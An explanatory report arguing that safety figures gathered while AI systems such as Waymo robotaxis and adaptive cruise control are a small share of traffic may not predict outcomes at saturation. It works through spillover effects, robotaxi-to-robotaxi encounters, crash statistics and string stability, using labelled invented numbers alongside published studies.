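# Why safety measured at low deployment share may not predict safety at saturation

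## What a safety measurement shows when AI systems are still rare

AI systems usually arrive a few at a time. A company puts several hundred driverless taxis into a city full of human drivers, or a firm runs a handful of trading programs in a market where people still place most of the orders. Regulators, insurers and the companies then rely on a count of what goes wrong when they decide whether to allow more. That count is taken while the system operates mostly among people. As the system spreads, it comes to operate mostly among copies of itself, and its accident rate can change even if the software stays the same.

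Driverless taxis are a good example because there is unusually rich data on them. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, separately counted crashes that an ordinary driver would report to the police. IIHS reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68 percent lower than the rate for human drivers.

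On an ordinary street, one such car keeps its distance, brakes early and waits when it is unsure, and the human drivers around it adapt: they overtake, wave it through, or lose patience and honk. If every car on the street were the same model, the absence of drunk or half-asleep drivers ought to help a lot, but there would also be nobody to improvise. If a parked van blocked the lane and the first car waited, the cars behind it would probably wait for the same reason. Waymo's cars can have driven very few of their miles on a street like that.

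The deployment share, written p, is the fraction of the relevant population (vehicles, trades, decisions, users) that the AI system handles. Saturation means a share at or near 100 percent. A low-share measurement is a safety figure measured when the share was a few percent or less. An interaction effect is a change in outcomes that depends on how many other AI systems are present, as well as on how one system behaves.

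By these definitions, the IIHS figure is clearly a low-share measurement. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the study period, while human drivers drove 222 billion miles in the same places, so Waymo's share was roughly 0.02 percent. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

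### Direct effect, spillover and global effect

Imagine a town with 1,000 cars, all driven by humans. Each car averages 0.10 crashes a year, so the town has 100 a year (counting a crash once for every car in it). The first automated car averages only 0.02. Suppose both rates rise linearly as automated cars spread. Human drivers get impatient and overtake badly, so their rate would reach 0.13 as the automated share nears 100 percent. Automated cars get in each other's way, so their rate would rise to 0.12.

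When an automated car replaces one human-driven car, that car's own crashes drop by 0.08 a year, which is the direct effect. The share of automated cars rises by a thousandth, so each of the other 999 cars has 0.00003 more crashes a year, or 0.03 in total. This is the spillover, the effect of one unit's treatment on the outcomes of other units. The town still has 0.05 fewer crashes a year. But if everyone switches, the town has 1,000 cars at 0.12 crashes each, or 120 crashes a year, up from 100. This change from 0 to 100 percent automated is the global effect, and here it has the opposite sign from the direct effect. The numbers are invented, but they are consistent with each other, so a car can be 80 percent safer than its neighbours and reduce the town's crashes when it arrives, yet leave the town with more crashes when everybody owns one.

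*Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (Hu, Li and Wager, 2021) proves that if treatment is assigned to each person independently at random, the average direct effect plus the average spillover equals the effect of slightly raising everyone's probability of treatment. On a graph of the town's crashes against the share of automated cars, that sum is the slope of the curve at the current share. The global effect is the total change from one end of the curve to the other. In the invented town, the slope starts at −0.05 crashes per converted car, passes zero at a share of about 36 percent, and ends at +0.09. Measuring the automated cars' own crashes at a low share gives one part of the slope at the left end of the graph.

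On its page, Waymo describes its research question as "what is the effect of Waymo's driving on the status quo." The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because the police data behind the human benchmark also leave out such vehicles. This is a reasonable way to compare two crash rates, but if two human drivers hit each other while swerving around a stopped Waymo, the crash doesn't count against Waymo unless one of them also hits the Waymo. Waymo argues on the same page that robotaxis could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising total driving by more than 80 percent. This follows only if the crash rates of Waymos and of everyone else stay the same as the fleet grows.

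Spillovers can also be good. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reports a driving-simulator experiment in which human drivers spent less time dangerously close to the vehicle ahead when more of the trucks were automated. This happened because people leave longer gaps behind trucks, and at higher automated shares they more often had a truck in front of them. The effect of the automated share disappeared once the analysis controlled for how long each person had spent behind a truck.

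### The no-interference assumption

Most safety comparisons are between treated and untreated units, such as automated and human-driven cars, or users with and without a new feature. The difference in outcomes estimates the global effect only if each unit's outcome does not depend on the treatment of others. This no-interference assumption is half of the "stable unit treatment value assumption" that Donald Rubin named in 1980. *Estimating Causal Effects Under Interference Using Bayesian Generalized Propensity Scores* (2018) states it formally. Let Z and Z′ be two lists of the treatment each unit receives. If unit i has the same entry in both, then Y<sub>i</sub>(Z) = Y<sub>i</sub>(Z′), where Y<sub>i</sub> is unit i's outcome.

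The other half of the assumption is that each treatment comes in only one version. Waymo's figures depart slightly from this too, since they pool miles from many software releases, though research on older safety features such as automatic braking has combined data from different manufacturers.

It helps to write down the town's average crash rate:

R(p) = p · a(p) + (1 − p) · h(p)

Here a(p) is the crash rate of automated cars at share p, and h(p) is the crash rate of human-driven cars. Without interference, both rates are constant, R(p) is a straight line, and comparing the two kinds of car at 1 percent gives the same result as comparing them at 99 percent. The invented town would go from 100 crashes to 20. With interference, a(p) and h(p) can rise or fall as p grows, and a measurement near p = 0 shows only their starting values.

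Besides biasing estimates, interference makes the effect of treatment ambiguous. Hu and colleagues point out that each of n units then has 2<sup>n</sup> possible outcomes, one for each way of assigning the treatment, so the effect is no longer a single number. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) instead averages a unit's own effect over the assignments the experiment could have produced. This average is well defined, but it describes the effect at the treatment share used in the experiment. *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (2021) concludes that the data generally cannot identify the global effect without further assumptions.

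Vaccine researchers have long faced this problem. According to *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, the no-interference assumption usually fails for infectious diseases, because one person's infection depends on who else is infected. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* explains the standard remedy, which uses two populations, one partly vaccinated and one unvaccinated. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people within the partly vaccinated population gives the direct effect, and comparing unvaccinated people across the two populations gives the spillover. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* defines an overall effect as the difference in a typical person's outcome between two vaccinated shares. When those shares are 0 and 100 percent, this is the global effect. A vaccine that also makes people less infectious protects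 their unvaccinated neighbours, so a comparison within one population can underestimate its benefit.

### Possible shapes of the risk curve

The table follows the same town of 1,000 cars under four sets of invented assumptions. In the first row, the steady fall, automated cars always have 0.02 crashes each per year and human-driven cars have 0.10. The second row uses the assumptions described above. In the third, automated cars start at 0.18 because they confuse people, and improve to 0.02 as they begin to deal mostly with each other. In the last row, automated cars have 0.02 until their share passes 60 percent, and 0.15 after that.

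| Shape | Automated car against human-driven car at 1% share | Town's crashes at 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 80% fewer crashes | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Fall, then rise | 79% fewer | 100 | 92 | 93 | 102 | 120 |
| Rise, then fall | 78% more | 100 | 110 | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Jump at a threshold | 80% fewer | 100 | 80 | 60 | 138 | 150 |

At a 1 percent share, no realistic amount of driving would distinguish the steady fall, the fall-then-rise and the threshold, but at saturation they lead to 20, 120 and 150 crashes respectively. The car that looks terrible at 1 percent ends up as good as the best of these. Low-share evidence can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and a regulator who banned every system with a poor early record would sometimes ban one that would have done well at saturation.

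*An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) studied vehicles that share their sensor data by radio, so that one can warn another about something hidden from view. Risk fell steadily as more vehicles had the radio, but the first half of adoption brought much less benefit than the second. In a crowded scenario from Changchun, China, 42 percent of the original risk remained when 90 percent of vehicles had the radio. A large reduction required a share above 90 to 95 percent, which is almost a threshold effect. A pilot with radios in 5 percent of vehicles would have shown disappointingly little benefit.

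The evidence that safety violations fall and then rise is weaker, at least in the intersection simulations of *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025). Violations averaged about 4,817 when 40 percent of vehicles were automated and connected, and 4,931 at 60 percent. The spread at 40 percent was about 1,570, so the small rise could easily be noise, and it seems safer to conclude that violations fall and then level off.

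*Freeway network design with exclusive lanes for automated vehicles* (2019) warned that safety might suffer during the transition, while automated and human-driven vehicles share the road, and suggested starting on freeways with separate lanes for automated vehicles. Whether safety appears to improve or worsen can also depend on which dangerous situations are counted. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) looked at cars that drive themselves but sometimes need a person to take over. As their share grew, dangerous situations involving a single vehicle became rarer, but those involving several vehicles became more common, and the total rose.

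Some statistics change with deployment share even when nobody's risk has changed. Waymo's page gives the example of injured people per mile. Suppose a fleet car and a car from outside the fleet each drive 100 miles and then collide, injuring two people. The fleet's rate is two injured people per 100 miles. If both cars belonged to the fleet, the same crash would halve the rate to two per 200 miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile instead, partly for this reason.

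### Share, number and local density

A system's deployment share depends on what it is measured against. Waymo had 27 percent of San Francisco's ride-hailing market by June 2025, according to a figure from the data firm YipitData reported in The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025), but its share of all driving in its cities had been around 0.02 percent over the IIHS study period. The relevant share depends on the harm: for collisions it is probably the share of all traffic, and for a stranded passenger looking for another ride it is the share of ride-hailing vehicles.

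The number of systems matters as well as their share of traffic. Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 in August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), but remained a tiny part of traffic. A fault that occurs once in 100 million miles would probably not have appeared in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, but would be expected two or three times in 271.3 million miles. Waymo issued three recalls between December 2025 and August 2026, as many as in the previous 22 months, while its spokesperson said that the rate of unusual failures was decreasing. The number of incidents can rise even as the rate falls, if mileage grows fast enough. Numbers also matter when many cars need help at once, as in the power cut of December 2025, when San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) counted over 1,500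 stalled Waymos.

Local density is the share of AI systems in one place at one time, and it can reach 100 percent even when the citywide share is negligible. Waymo once programmed its cars to honk when another car reversed too close to them. The company told CBS News that the feature was "working great in the city" (*Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*). But in Waymo's San Francisco car park, nearly every car reversing nearby was another Waymo, and the cars honked at each other at four in the morning. The failure was harmless and Waymo fixed it with a software update, but driving on city streets had not revealed it.

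The same thing can happen on open roads. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymos lined up behind one van on a San Francisco street, apparently because they would not cross a double solid line to pass it. *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports that residents of Westchester, Los Angeles, complained that the cars were filling their blocks at all hours.

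The benefits of automated cars also depend on how they are spaced. *A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay* (2025) notes that a share of about 5 percent can be enough to calm stop-and-go traffic if the automated cars are evenly spread, but more may be needed if they are not. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) simulated traffic using behaviour drawn from recordings of real vehicles. Speed disturbances generally grew most where automated cars were both common and bunched together, and the share of automated cars alone did not predict how far the disturbances would spread.

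Waymo argued in June 2026 that its safety record had held up as it expanded into airports and into Atlanta, where its cars had 86 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. This is good evidence that the direct effect carries over from one place to another, but much weaker evidence about saturation, because Waymo's cars were presumably a small share of traffic in all of those places.

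The same gap exists for AI agents, which are programs that plan and act on someone's behalf. Developers build and test them in isolation even though they will soon interact, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warned in 2025. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) adds that a catalogue of possible failures cannot settle whether a risk appears only above some population size, because answering that requires knowing the mechanism. The simplest mechanism is that two AI systems seldom meet until both are common. In traffic, the mix of automated and human-driven vehicles also changes how disturbances travel down a line of cars. Copies of one system can make the same mistake at the same moment, and fleets of robotaxis or agents can compete for road space, servers or human help that was ample for a few of them. Trading programs react to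 prices they have moved, and recommender systems learn from behaviour they have already shaped.

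## Encounters between AI systems become common only at high share

Most collisions between vehicles involve two of them, so counting pairs shows how rarely AI systems meet while they are uncommon. Suppose each encounter involves two cars drawn independently from all traffic, and each car is automated with probability p. Then both cars are automated with probability p², and both have human drivers with probability (1 − p)². The probability of a mixed encounter is 2p(1 − p), because either car can be the automated one.

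When 1 percent of cars are automated, 98.01 percent of encounters are between two human drivers, 1.98 percent are mixed, and 0.01 percent are between two automated cars. If the share of automated cars doubles, mixed encounters roughly double, but encounters between automated cars quadruple. Encounters between automated cars don't outnumber mixed ones until the share passes two thirds.

Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, built a model of accident law on these proportions. They multiplied each one by the probability that such an encounter ends in a crash, and added up the results. Let h be the risk in an encounter between two human drivers, m the risk in a mixed encounter, and a the risk when two automated cars meet. The average risk per encounter is then

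R(p) = h(1 − p)² + 2mp(1 − p) + ap²

### A worked example

Let h = 1, which makes an encounter between two human drivers the unit of risk, and let m = 0.5, so that a mixed encounter is half as dangerous. These numbers are invented. The formula simplifies to

R(p) = 1 − p + ap²

Only the last term contains a, and that term is very small at low shares. The value of a could be 3 if the cars misread each other, or 0.2 if they predict each other well. At a 1 percent share, average risk is 0.9903 if a = 3 and 0.9900 if a = 0.2, a difference of about 0.03 percent. At saturation, average risk equals a, so it would be 3 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

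If a = 3, risk falls to 0.92 when p is about 17 percent, then rises. It passes its starting value at 33 percent and reaches 1.25 when half the cars are automated. A regulator who watched the first 15 points of adoption would have seen only improvement. With these values of h and m, risk starts rising at a share of 1/(2a), so moderately bad interactions stay hidden for longer than very bad ones. If a were 30, risk would start rising at a share below 2 percent.

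Di and colleagues assume that a crash becomes less likely as either vehicle takes more care. In a simple version of this assumption, the two vehicles' effects on risk multiply. A car that halves the risk when it meets a human driver would halve it again when it meets a copy of itself, and a would be 0.25. A value of 3 would require a failure specific to encounters between copies, such as both cars giving way and then both going. The lower value seems more likely for collisions, but this is a guess about mechanisms that a crash record at a 1 percent share could not confirm.

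### The robotaxi crash record

Most of the evidence on driverless crashes comes from Waymo, partly because it publishes its mileage. Waymo divides the number of crashes it must report to the federal government by its driverless miles. It compares this rate with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

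Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark, a reduction of 82 percent. The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. Allowing for random variation in a count of that size, the true reduction is between about 79 and 85 percent. For serious-injury crashes, the figures imply three where human drivers would have had about 58, and the range for the reduction is wider, from about 85 to 99 percent. These ranges don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark. Waymo acknowledges that the adjustment for unreported crashes adds uncertainty that is hard to calculate.

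The independent IIHS study used a narrower set of crashes. Its researchers took the federal reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents off public roads, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). With only 64 crashes, the 68 percent reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent.

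Waymo's share of traffic in that study was about 0.02 percent. If vehicles mixed randomly, roughly one in 4,400 of a Waymo's encounters would have been with another Waymo. The share has grown since. Waymo drove about 220 million more miles in the following 18 months, and if human drivers in those cities kept up their earlier yearly mileage, its share over that period was very roughly a quarter of a percent, which would put another Waymo in about one encounter in 400.

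At shares this low, a robotaxi's crash rate almost entirely measures m, the risk of meeting human drivers, and the evidence on m is good. If the IIHS figure is accurate, m is about a third of h. For a city full of Waymos to have as many crashes as a city full of human drivers, an encounter between two Waymos would have to be about three times as dangerous as one between a Waymo and a human driver. That margin is comfortable, but nobody has measured whether encounters between Waymos stay within it.

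The remaining types of crash give some reason for optimism. Of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end crashes. These were only 48 percent below the benchmark, while crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent below it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined who hits whom, using federal reports from every operator of automated driving systems (ADS). In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only 0.12 times for every time they were hit from behind (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.23). Among human drivers the ratio is about 1, since nearly every rear-end crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit.

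Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a typical crash. A Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes, perhaps suddenly, to avoid a dog, and the vehicle behind hit the Waymo. If that vehicle had been another Waymo, it would probably have stopped in time. Replacing inattentive human drivers with machines ought to prevent many of these crashes, which is a reason to expect a low value of a.

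*Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic* supports the same conclusion. It analysed federal reports and found that the most unusual robotaxi crashes more often involved strange behaviour by the other party. Replacing human drivers would remove some of that behaviour, but pedestrians and cyclists would remain.

Robotaxis have a good record of not hitting the vehicle ahead, but a person has usually been driving that vehicle. When a robotaxi brakes hard for a dog, one copy may be able to follow it easily, but a line of ten may have more trouble. This depends on string stability, which is whether a disturbance shrinks as it passes back along the line.

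The record also provides very little evidence about freeways, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. How two robotaxis behave towards each other at freeway speed is therefore largely unmeasured, and may remain so for a while. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, and that the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide.

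### Robotaxis meeting robotaxis

The best-known encounter between robotaxis took place in Waymo's San Francisco car park in the summer of 2024, when the cars honked at each other. The share of automated cars was close to 100 percent in the car park but tiny on the streets outside. Waymo said it "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots" (Marcus, 2024, *San Francisco residents fed up with self-driving cars that won’t stop honking*). After the company updated the software, a neighbour's livestream showed scores of the cars manoeuvring around each other without honking.

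On 6 December 2025, two Waymo robotaxis made contact at low speed while turning around on a dead-end street in San Francisco, blocking a third that was coming downhill. According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, the cars were unoccupied and a man in a yellow vest came to resolve the standoff. A few days later, several Waymos blocked traffic in both directions in the South of Market district because one of them had trouble getting into a garage. A resident said such jams could delay people by 10 or 15 minutes.

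In May 2026 something similar happened in Atlanta, where Waymo had driven far fewer miles than in San Francisco. A resident of a dead-end street told WSB-TV that about 50 of the cars had come through between six and seven one morning. In *Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood, circling cul-de-sacs and alarming families*, Stimson (2026) attributed this to an apparent routing problem and described video of several cars causing a backup. A cul-de-sac has very little other traffic at that hour, so most of the cars on it may well have been Waymos.

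When robotaxis block one another, clearing the jam can require them to move in a particular order. Bryant Walker Smith noticed this in images of the December 2025 power cut, when some robotaxis were blocking others. He argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that freeing the right car first may be hard if the software and the remote staff treat each vehicle as independent. A human driver stuck behind a stopped robotaxi can often reverse or wave at somebody, but two robotaxis waiting for each other to move have no such obvious way out unless someone has designed one.

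All of these incidents involved obstruction. The only collision was trivial, and nobody was in the cars. This fits the guess that a is low for crashes, but it also means that injury statistics reveal little about how robotaxis interact. Robotaxis tend to gather when they are empty, on the way to a garage or while waiting for the next customer. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger.

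Jang found that 52 percent of crashes involving driverless cars involved one with no passenger. Among the crashes severe enough to compare with human ones, 14 percent of those with an empty robotaxi injured someone, compared with 44 percent of those with a robotaxi carrying a passenger. When two empty cars collide, there is usually nobody to hurt. The same behaviour could matter much more if both cars were carrying people, or if an ambulance were behind them.

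### Sorting crashes by who was on the other side

Waymo divides its crashes into 11 types, such as intersection, rear-end and pedestrian crashes, but none is a collision with another automated car. Jang sorts crashes by type and by which vehicle hit the other. For judging safety at saturation, it would be more useful to know whether the other vehicle was also automated.

In the worked example, a fraction p of an automated car's encounters are with other automated cars, so its risk per encounter is m(1 − p) + ap. The table gives this risk for several shares, and the proportion of an automated car's crashes that involve another automated car.

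| Automated share of traffic | Automated car's risk if a = 3 | Risk if a = 0.2 | Crashes with another automated car if a = 3 | If a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.506 | 0.499 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.525 | 0.497 | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.47 | 40% | 4% |
| 50% | 1.75 | 0.35 | 86% | 29% |

At a 1 percent share, the automated car's overall risk differs by less than 6 percent between the two cases. Detecting a difference that small would take well over a thousand crashes, and even then an analyst could not tell whether a was high or m was slightly higher than expected. Sorting crashes by whether the other car was automated can distinguish the cases much sooner, because the proportion involving another automated car differs by a factor of 14. After 200 crashes, an analyst would expect about 11 with another automated car if a = 3 and about one if a = 0.2.

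Even Waymo's current record might provide some evidence. Assuming its share has averaged about a quarter of a percent and the invented values of m and a are right, two or three of its 183 injury crashes would have been with another Waymo if a = 3, and probably none if a = 0.2. A count of zero would be only mildly reassuring, because the cars are often empty when they meet.

Sorting would also help to explain differences between cities. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. The difference more likely comes from the streets, the human benchmark or the choice of which crashes to include than from encounters between robotaxis. Even if 1 percent of San Francisco's traffic had been automated, which is probably far too high for the years in the study, an encounter between two robotaxis would have to be about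 40 times as dangerous as one between two human drivers to account for the gap. Nearly two thirds of Waymo's crashes in the city would then have been with other robotaxis, and somebody would have noticed. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes also show the opposite pattern, with a reduction of 90 percent in San Francisco and 71 percent in Phoenix.

Assuming random mixing underestimates how often robotaxis meet. At a 1 percent share, random mixing puts the chance that 23 cars in a row are all automated at one in 10<sup>46</sup>, yet Herger describes a line of 23 behind a single van. Robotaxis cluster because they share depots, charging stations, popular pick-up points and routing software. If 5 percent of a Waymo's encounters took place in spots where nearly every car is a Waymo, it would meet other Waymos about 20 times as often as a citywide share of 0.25 percent implies.

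Much of the experience needed to measure a already exists, but the crash studies leave out a good deal of it. IIHS removed incidents that were not on public roads. Jang dropped 222 reports from parking lots, about 7 percent of those in which the automation was confirmed to be on. Waymo's comparison omits its own cars when they are in valid parking spaces. These choices are sensible for a comparison with police records, which leave out most such incidents, but they exclude the places where robotaxis are most likely to run into each other.

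A study of depots and airport pick-up lanes could count those incidents along with near misses, hard braking and minutes spent blocked, which are all far more common than injuries. It could compare the same kerb at hours when 5 percent of the cars are automated and at hours when half are. Cars in a depot move slowly, so the results would be weak evidence about fast roads. An airport is a better test, because the cars there carry passengers and have to deal with impatient people as well as with each other.

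Operators can best identify crashes between robotaxis, since they know when the other vehicle was one of their own. Outsiders have to rely on the descriptions that operators write in federal reports. When Jang used a language model to read these descriptions, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the damage indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle. Telling whether the other car was a robotaxi is probably easier than telling which vehicle hit the other, but it would be more reliable for operators to publish which crashes involved two robotaxis.

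### What a model of pairs leaves out

A sum over pairs of vehicles leaves out crashes that involve only one. The total risk from cars leaving the road on their own changes linearly with deployment share, and IIHS found that Waymos had 85 percent fewer of these crashes. Leaving out interactions among three or more vehicles is a more serious omission. In the December 2025 standoff, two cars touched and a third was stuck, and a sum over pairs would miss the harm to anyone waiting behind them because it depended on all three.

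The model also treats encounters as independent events. If a bad software update or a power cut affects every robotaxi at once, hundreds of encounters go wrong together. The worst day of the year becomes much worse, even though the average risk over the year might barely change. Such shared shocks can do harm even if no two robotaxis ever meet.

The formula also omits the number of robotaxis and uses only their share of traffic. But a team of remote assistants that can answer 50 requests at once will cope with a fleet of 500 and may fail with one of 5,000, whether those cars make up 1 percent of traffic or 90 percent. Limited capacity can therefore make each robotaxi more dangerous as the fleet grows, even if the mix of cars it meets stays the same.

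Finally, h, m and a are constants in the model, although people change how they drive once they are used to robotaxis. Di and colleagues built their model partly to study this change. Drivers who believe the other car will always get out of the way have less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than they followed human-driven ones, and could exploit them by merging abruptly in front of them. In one of the studies, however, only drivers who trusted the technology kept a shorter gap.

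The evidence that such habits grow with the share of automated vehicles is weaker. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* reports a driving-simulator experiment in which 63 people had 113 rear-end conflicts, 44 percent of which coincided with a recorded contact. The conflict rate stayed at around three per 100 kilometres regardless of the share of automated trucks. An experiment of that size could easily have missed a modest change, and its drivers did not have months of commuting to learn that automated vehicles give way. If drivers do learn this, m will rise, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers could shrink well before robotaxis are common enough to meet each other often.

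## Automated and human-driven vehicles in the same traffic

A car that never hits the vehicle ahead can still disrupt traffic several cars back. When a driver brakes, the next driver reacts a moment later and often brakes slightly harder to compensate. If this repeats down a line of cars, light braking at the front can bring the twentieth car to a stop. Stop-and-go waves can form this way on busy roads without any accident or lane closure. They mostly waste time and fuel, but also make people brake hard for no visible reason, which probably leads to some rear-end crashes. A crash ten cars behind a braking Waymo would not appear in Waymo's record.

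A line of mixed traffic is string stable when disturbances shrink as they pass backwards through it, which depends partly on how many of the vehicles are automated.

### How a disturbance grows or dies out

Suppose one car slows by 10 mph and the car behind it slows by 9 mph. The second car's gain, written G, is 0.9. Each car multiplies the disturbance by its own gain, so the disturbance after 20 cars is the original one times the product of 20 gains. Multiplying gains is the same as adding their logarithms. In a long line with an automated share p, each car therefore adds, on average,

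p · ln(G<sub>AI</sub>) + (1 − p) · ln(G<sub>human</sub>)

to the logarithm of the disturbance. If this is negative, the disturbance dies out. If it is positive, the disturbance grows.

Let G<sub>human</sub> = 1.05 and G<sub>AI</sub> = 0.90, which are invented values. A line of human drivers is then unstable, and the sum reaches zero when p is about 32 percent. Disturbances grow below this critical share and die out above it. The table shows the size of a disturbance after 20 cars, relative to its original size, for these gains and two other pairs.

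| Automated cars out of 20 | Human 1.05, automated 0.90 | Human 1.05, automated 1.10 | Human 0.97, automated 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.78 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 3.35 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 4.22 | 1.91 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 6.73 | 6.73 |

A single automated car with a gain of 1.10 turns a 2 mph slowdown into one of 2.2 mph, a difference nobody would notice. But 20 of them in a row amplify the slowdown 6.7 times, to more than 13 mph. In the last column, human drivers damp disturbances and automated cars amplify them, so the line becomes unstable once about 24 percent of the cars are automated.

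In this simple model, the order of the cars doesn't affect the size of the disturbance at the end of the line, but it does affect how large the disturbance gets along the way. Suppose ten cars have a gain of 1.10 and ten have a gain of 0.90. If they alternate, the disturbance never exceeds 1.10 times its original size. If the ten amplifying cars come first, it reaches 2.6 times its original size before the other ten reduce it. Robotaxis that cluster could therefore create a large local disturbance on a road that is stable overall.

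### Commercial cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a set gap behind the vehicle ahead while a person steers. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested it in seven 2018 models from two makes, over more than 1,200 miles of driving. A lead car changed speed according to a script, and the test car followed with its ACC on. The researchers then fitted a simple rule to each car's behaviour:

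acceleration = k<sub>1</sub>(s − η − Tv) + k<sub>2</sub>Δv

Here s is the gap to the car ahead, v is the follower's speed, and Δv is how much faster the car ahead is going. T is the target time gap, η is the gap at a standstill, and k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> set how strongly the follower reacts to errors in its gap and to differences in speed. The fitted rule also includes a sensor delay.

Without the delay, cars that follow this rule damp disturbances of every frequency only if k<sub>1</sub>T² + 2k<sub>2</sub>T is at least 2. For the seven fitted models, this sum is between 0.30 and 0.89. Longer gaps and stronger reactions to speed differences both increase it, while a delay generally makes disturbances harder to damp. Gunter and colleagues included the delay in their stability analysis and found that all seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

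The researchers checked this result with eight real cars. A lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and seven identical cars followed it using adaptive cruise control (ACC) set to the shortest gap. The 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph by the last car, which implies that each following car amplified it by an average factor of about 1.23. The fitted model had predicted less growth, so it may understate how unstable the real cars are.

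In a line of seven cars using adaptive cruise control (ACC), a small slowdown led the last car to drop below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC worked, and hand control back to its driver. This happened when the traffic ahead was braking hardest. A single ACC car among human drivers would rarely cause such a handover. This failure may become less common, since the other make in the test had ACC that could stop the car completely.

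A string-unstable system amplifies some disturbances but may still damp others. An earlier test of a 2015 luxury electric car, reported in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), found that its ACC was also string unstable, but that moderately long lines of such cars would still damp some disturbances. The later paper also cautions that commercial ACC might outperform human drivers even if its gain is above 1.

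### Whether human drivers amplify disturbances

The first two columns of the table assume that human drivers amplify disturbances, as traffic theory has traditionally predicted. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, found the opposite in an experiment in Hefei, China. In a line of 25 human-driven cars whose leader averaged about 39 km/h, small speed changes faded and no wave formed. When they simulated a line of ACC cars with the values Gunter and colleagues had fitted, six waves of slow traffic formed and grew. Across their simulated scenarios, this amplification was associated with fuel use about 2.7 to 5 times as high.

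Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how people choose their gaps. The ACC systems in their data kept a nearly constant time gap at every speed. Human drivers sometimes left much more room above a certain speed, and they could use up the extra room gradually instead of braking. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment compares real people with simulated ACC vehicles, because no large dataset exists for lines of real ones.

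Human drivers do create waves in some conditions, as the ring-road experiments below show. Speed probably explains much of the difference between conditions. Lyu and colleagues cite line experiments and freeway data in which traffic tended to become unstable below a speed of about 8 to 11 metres per second. The Hefei run, at about 10.8 metres per second, was near the top of that range. If G<sub>human</sub> is above 1 in slow traffic and below 1 in faster traffic, the same automated car could calm one road and disturb another, and there is no single critical share for a city.

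The results of Lyu and colleagues' simulations also depend heavily on speed. They simulated lines of 100 vehicles and looked at the worst 5 percent of runs. Where automated cars were common and bunched together, disturbances in those runs grew by a factor of up to about 3.5 at 10 metres per second, 1.4 at 20, and less than 1.05 at 30. A factor of 3.5 over 100 vehicles requires an average gain of only about 1.013 per vehicle, which a test with two cars is unlikely to distinguish from 1.

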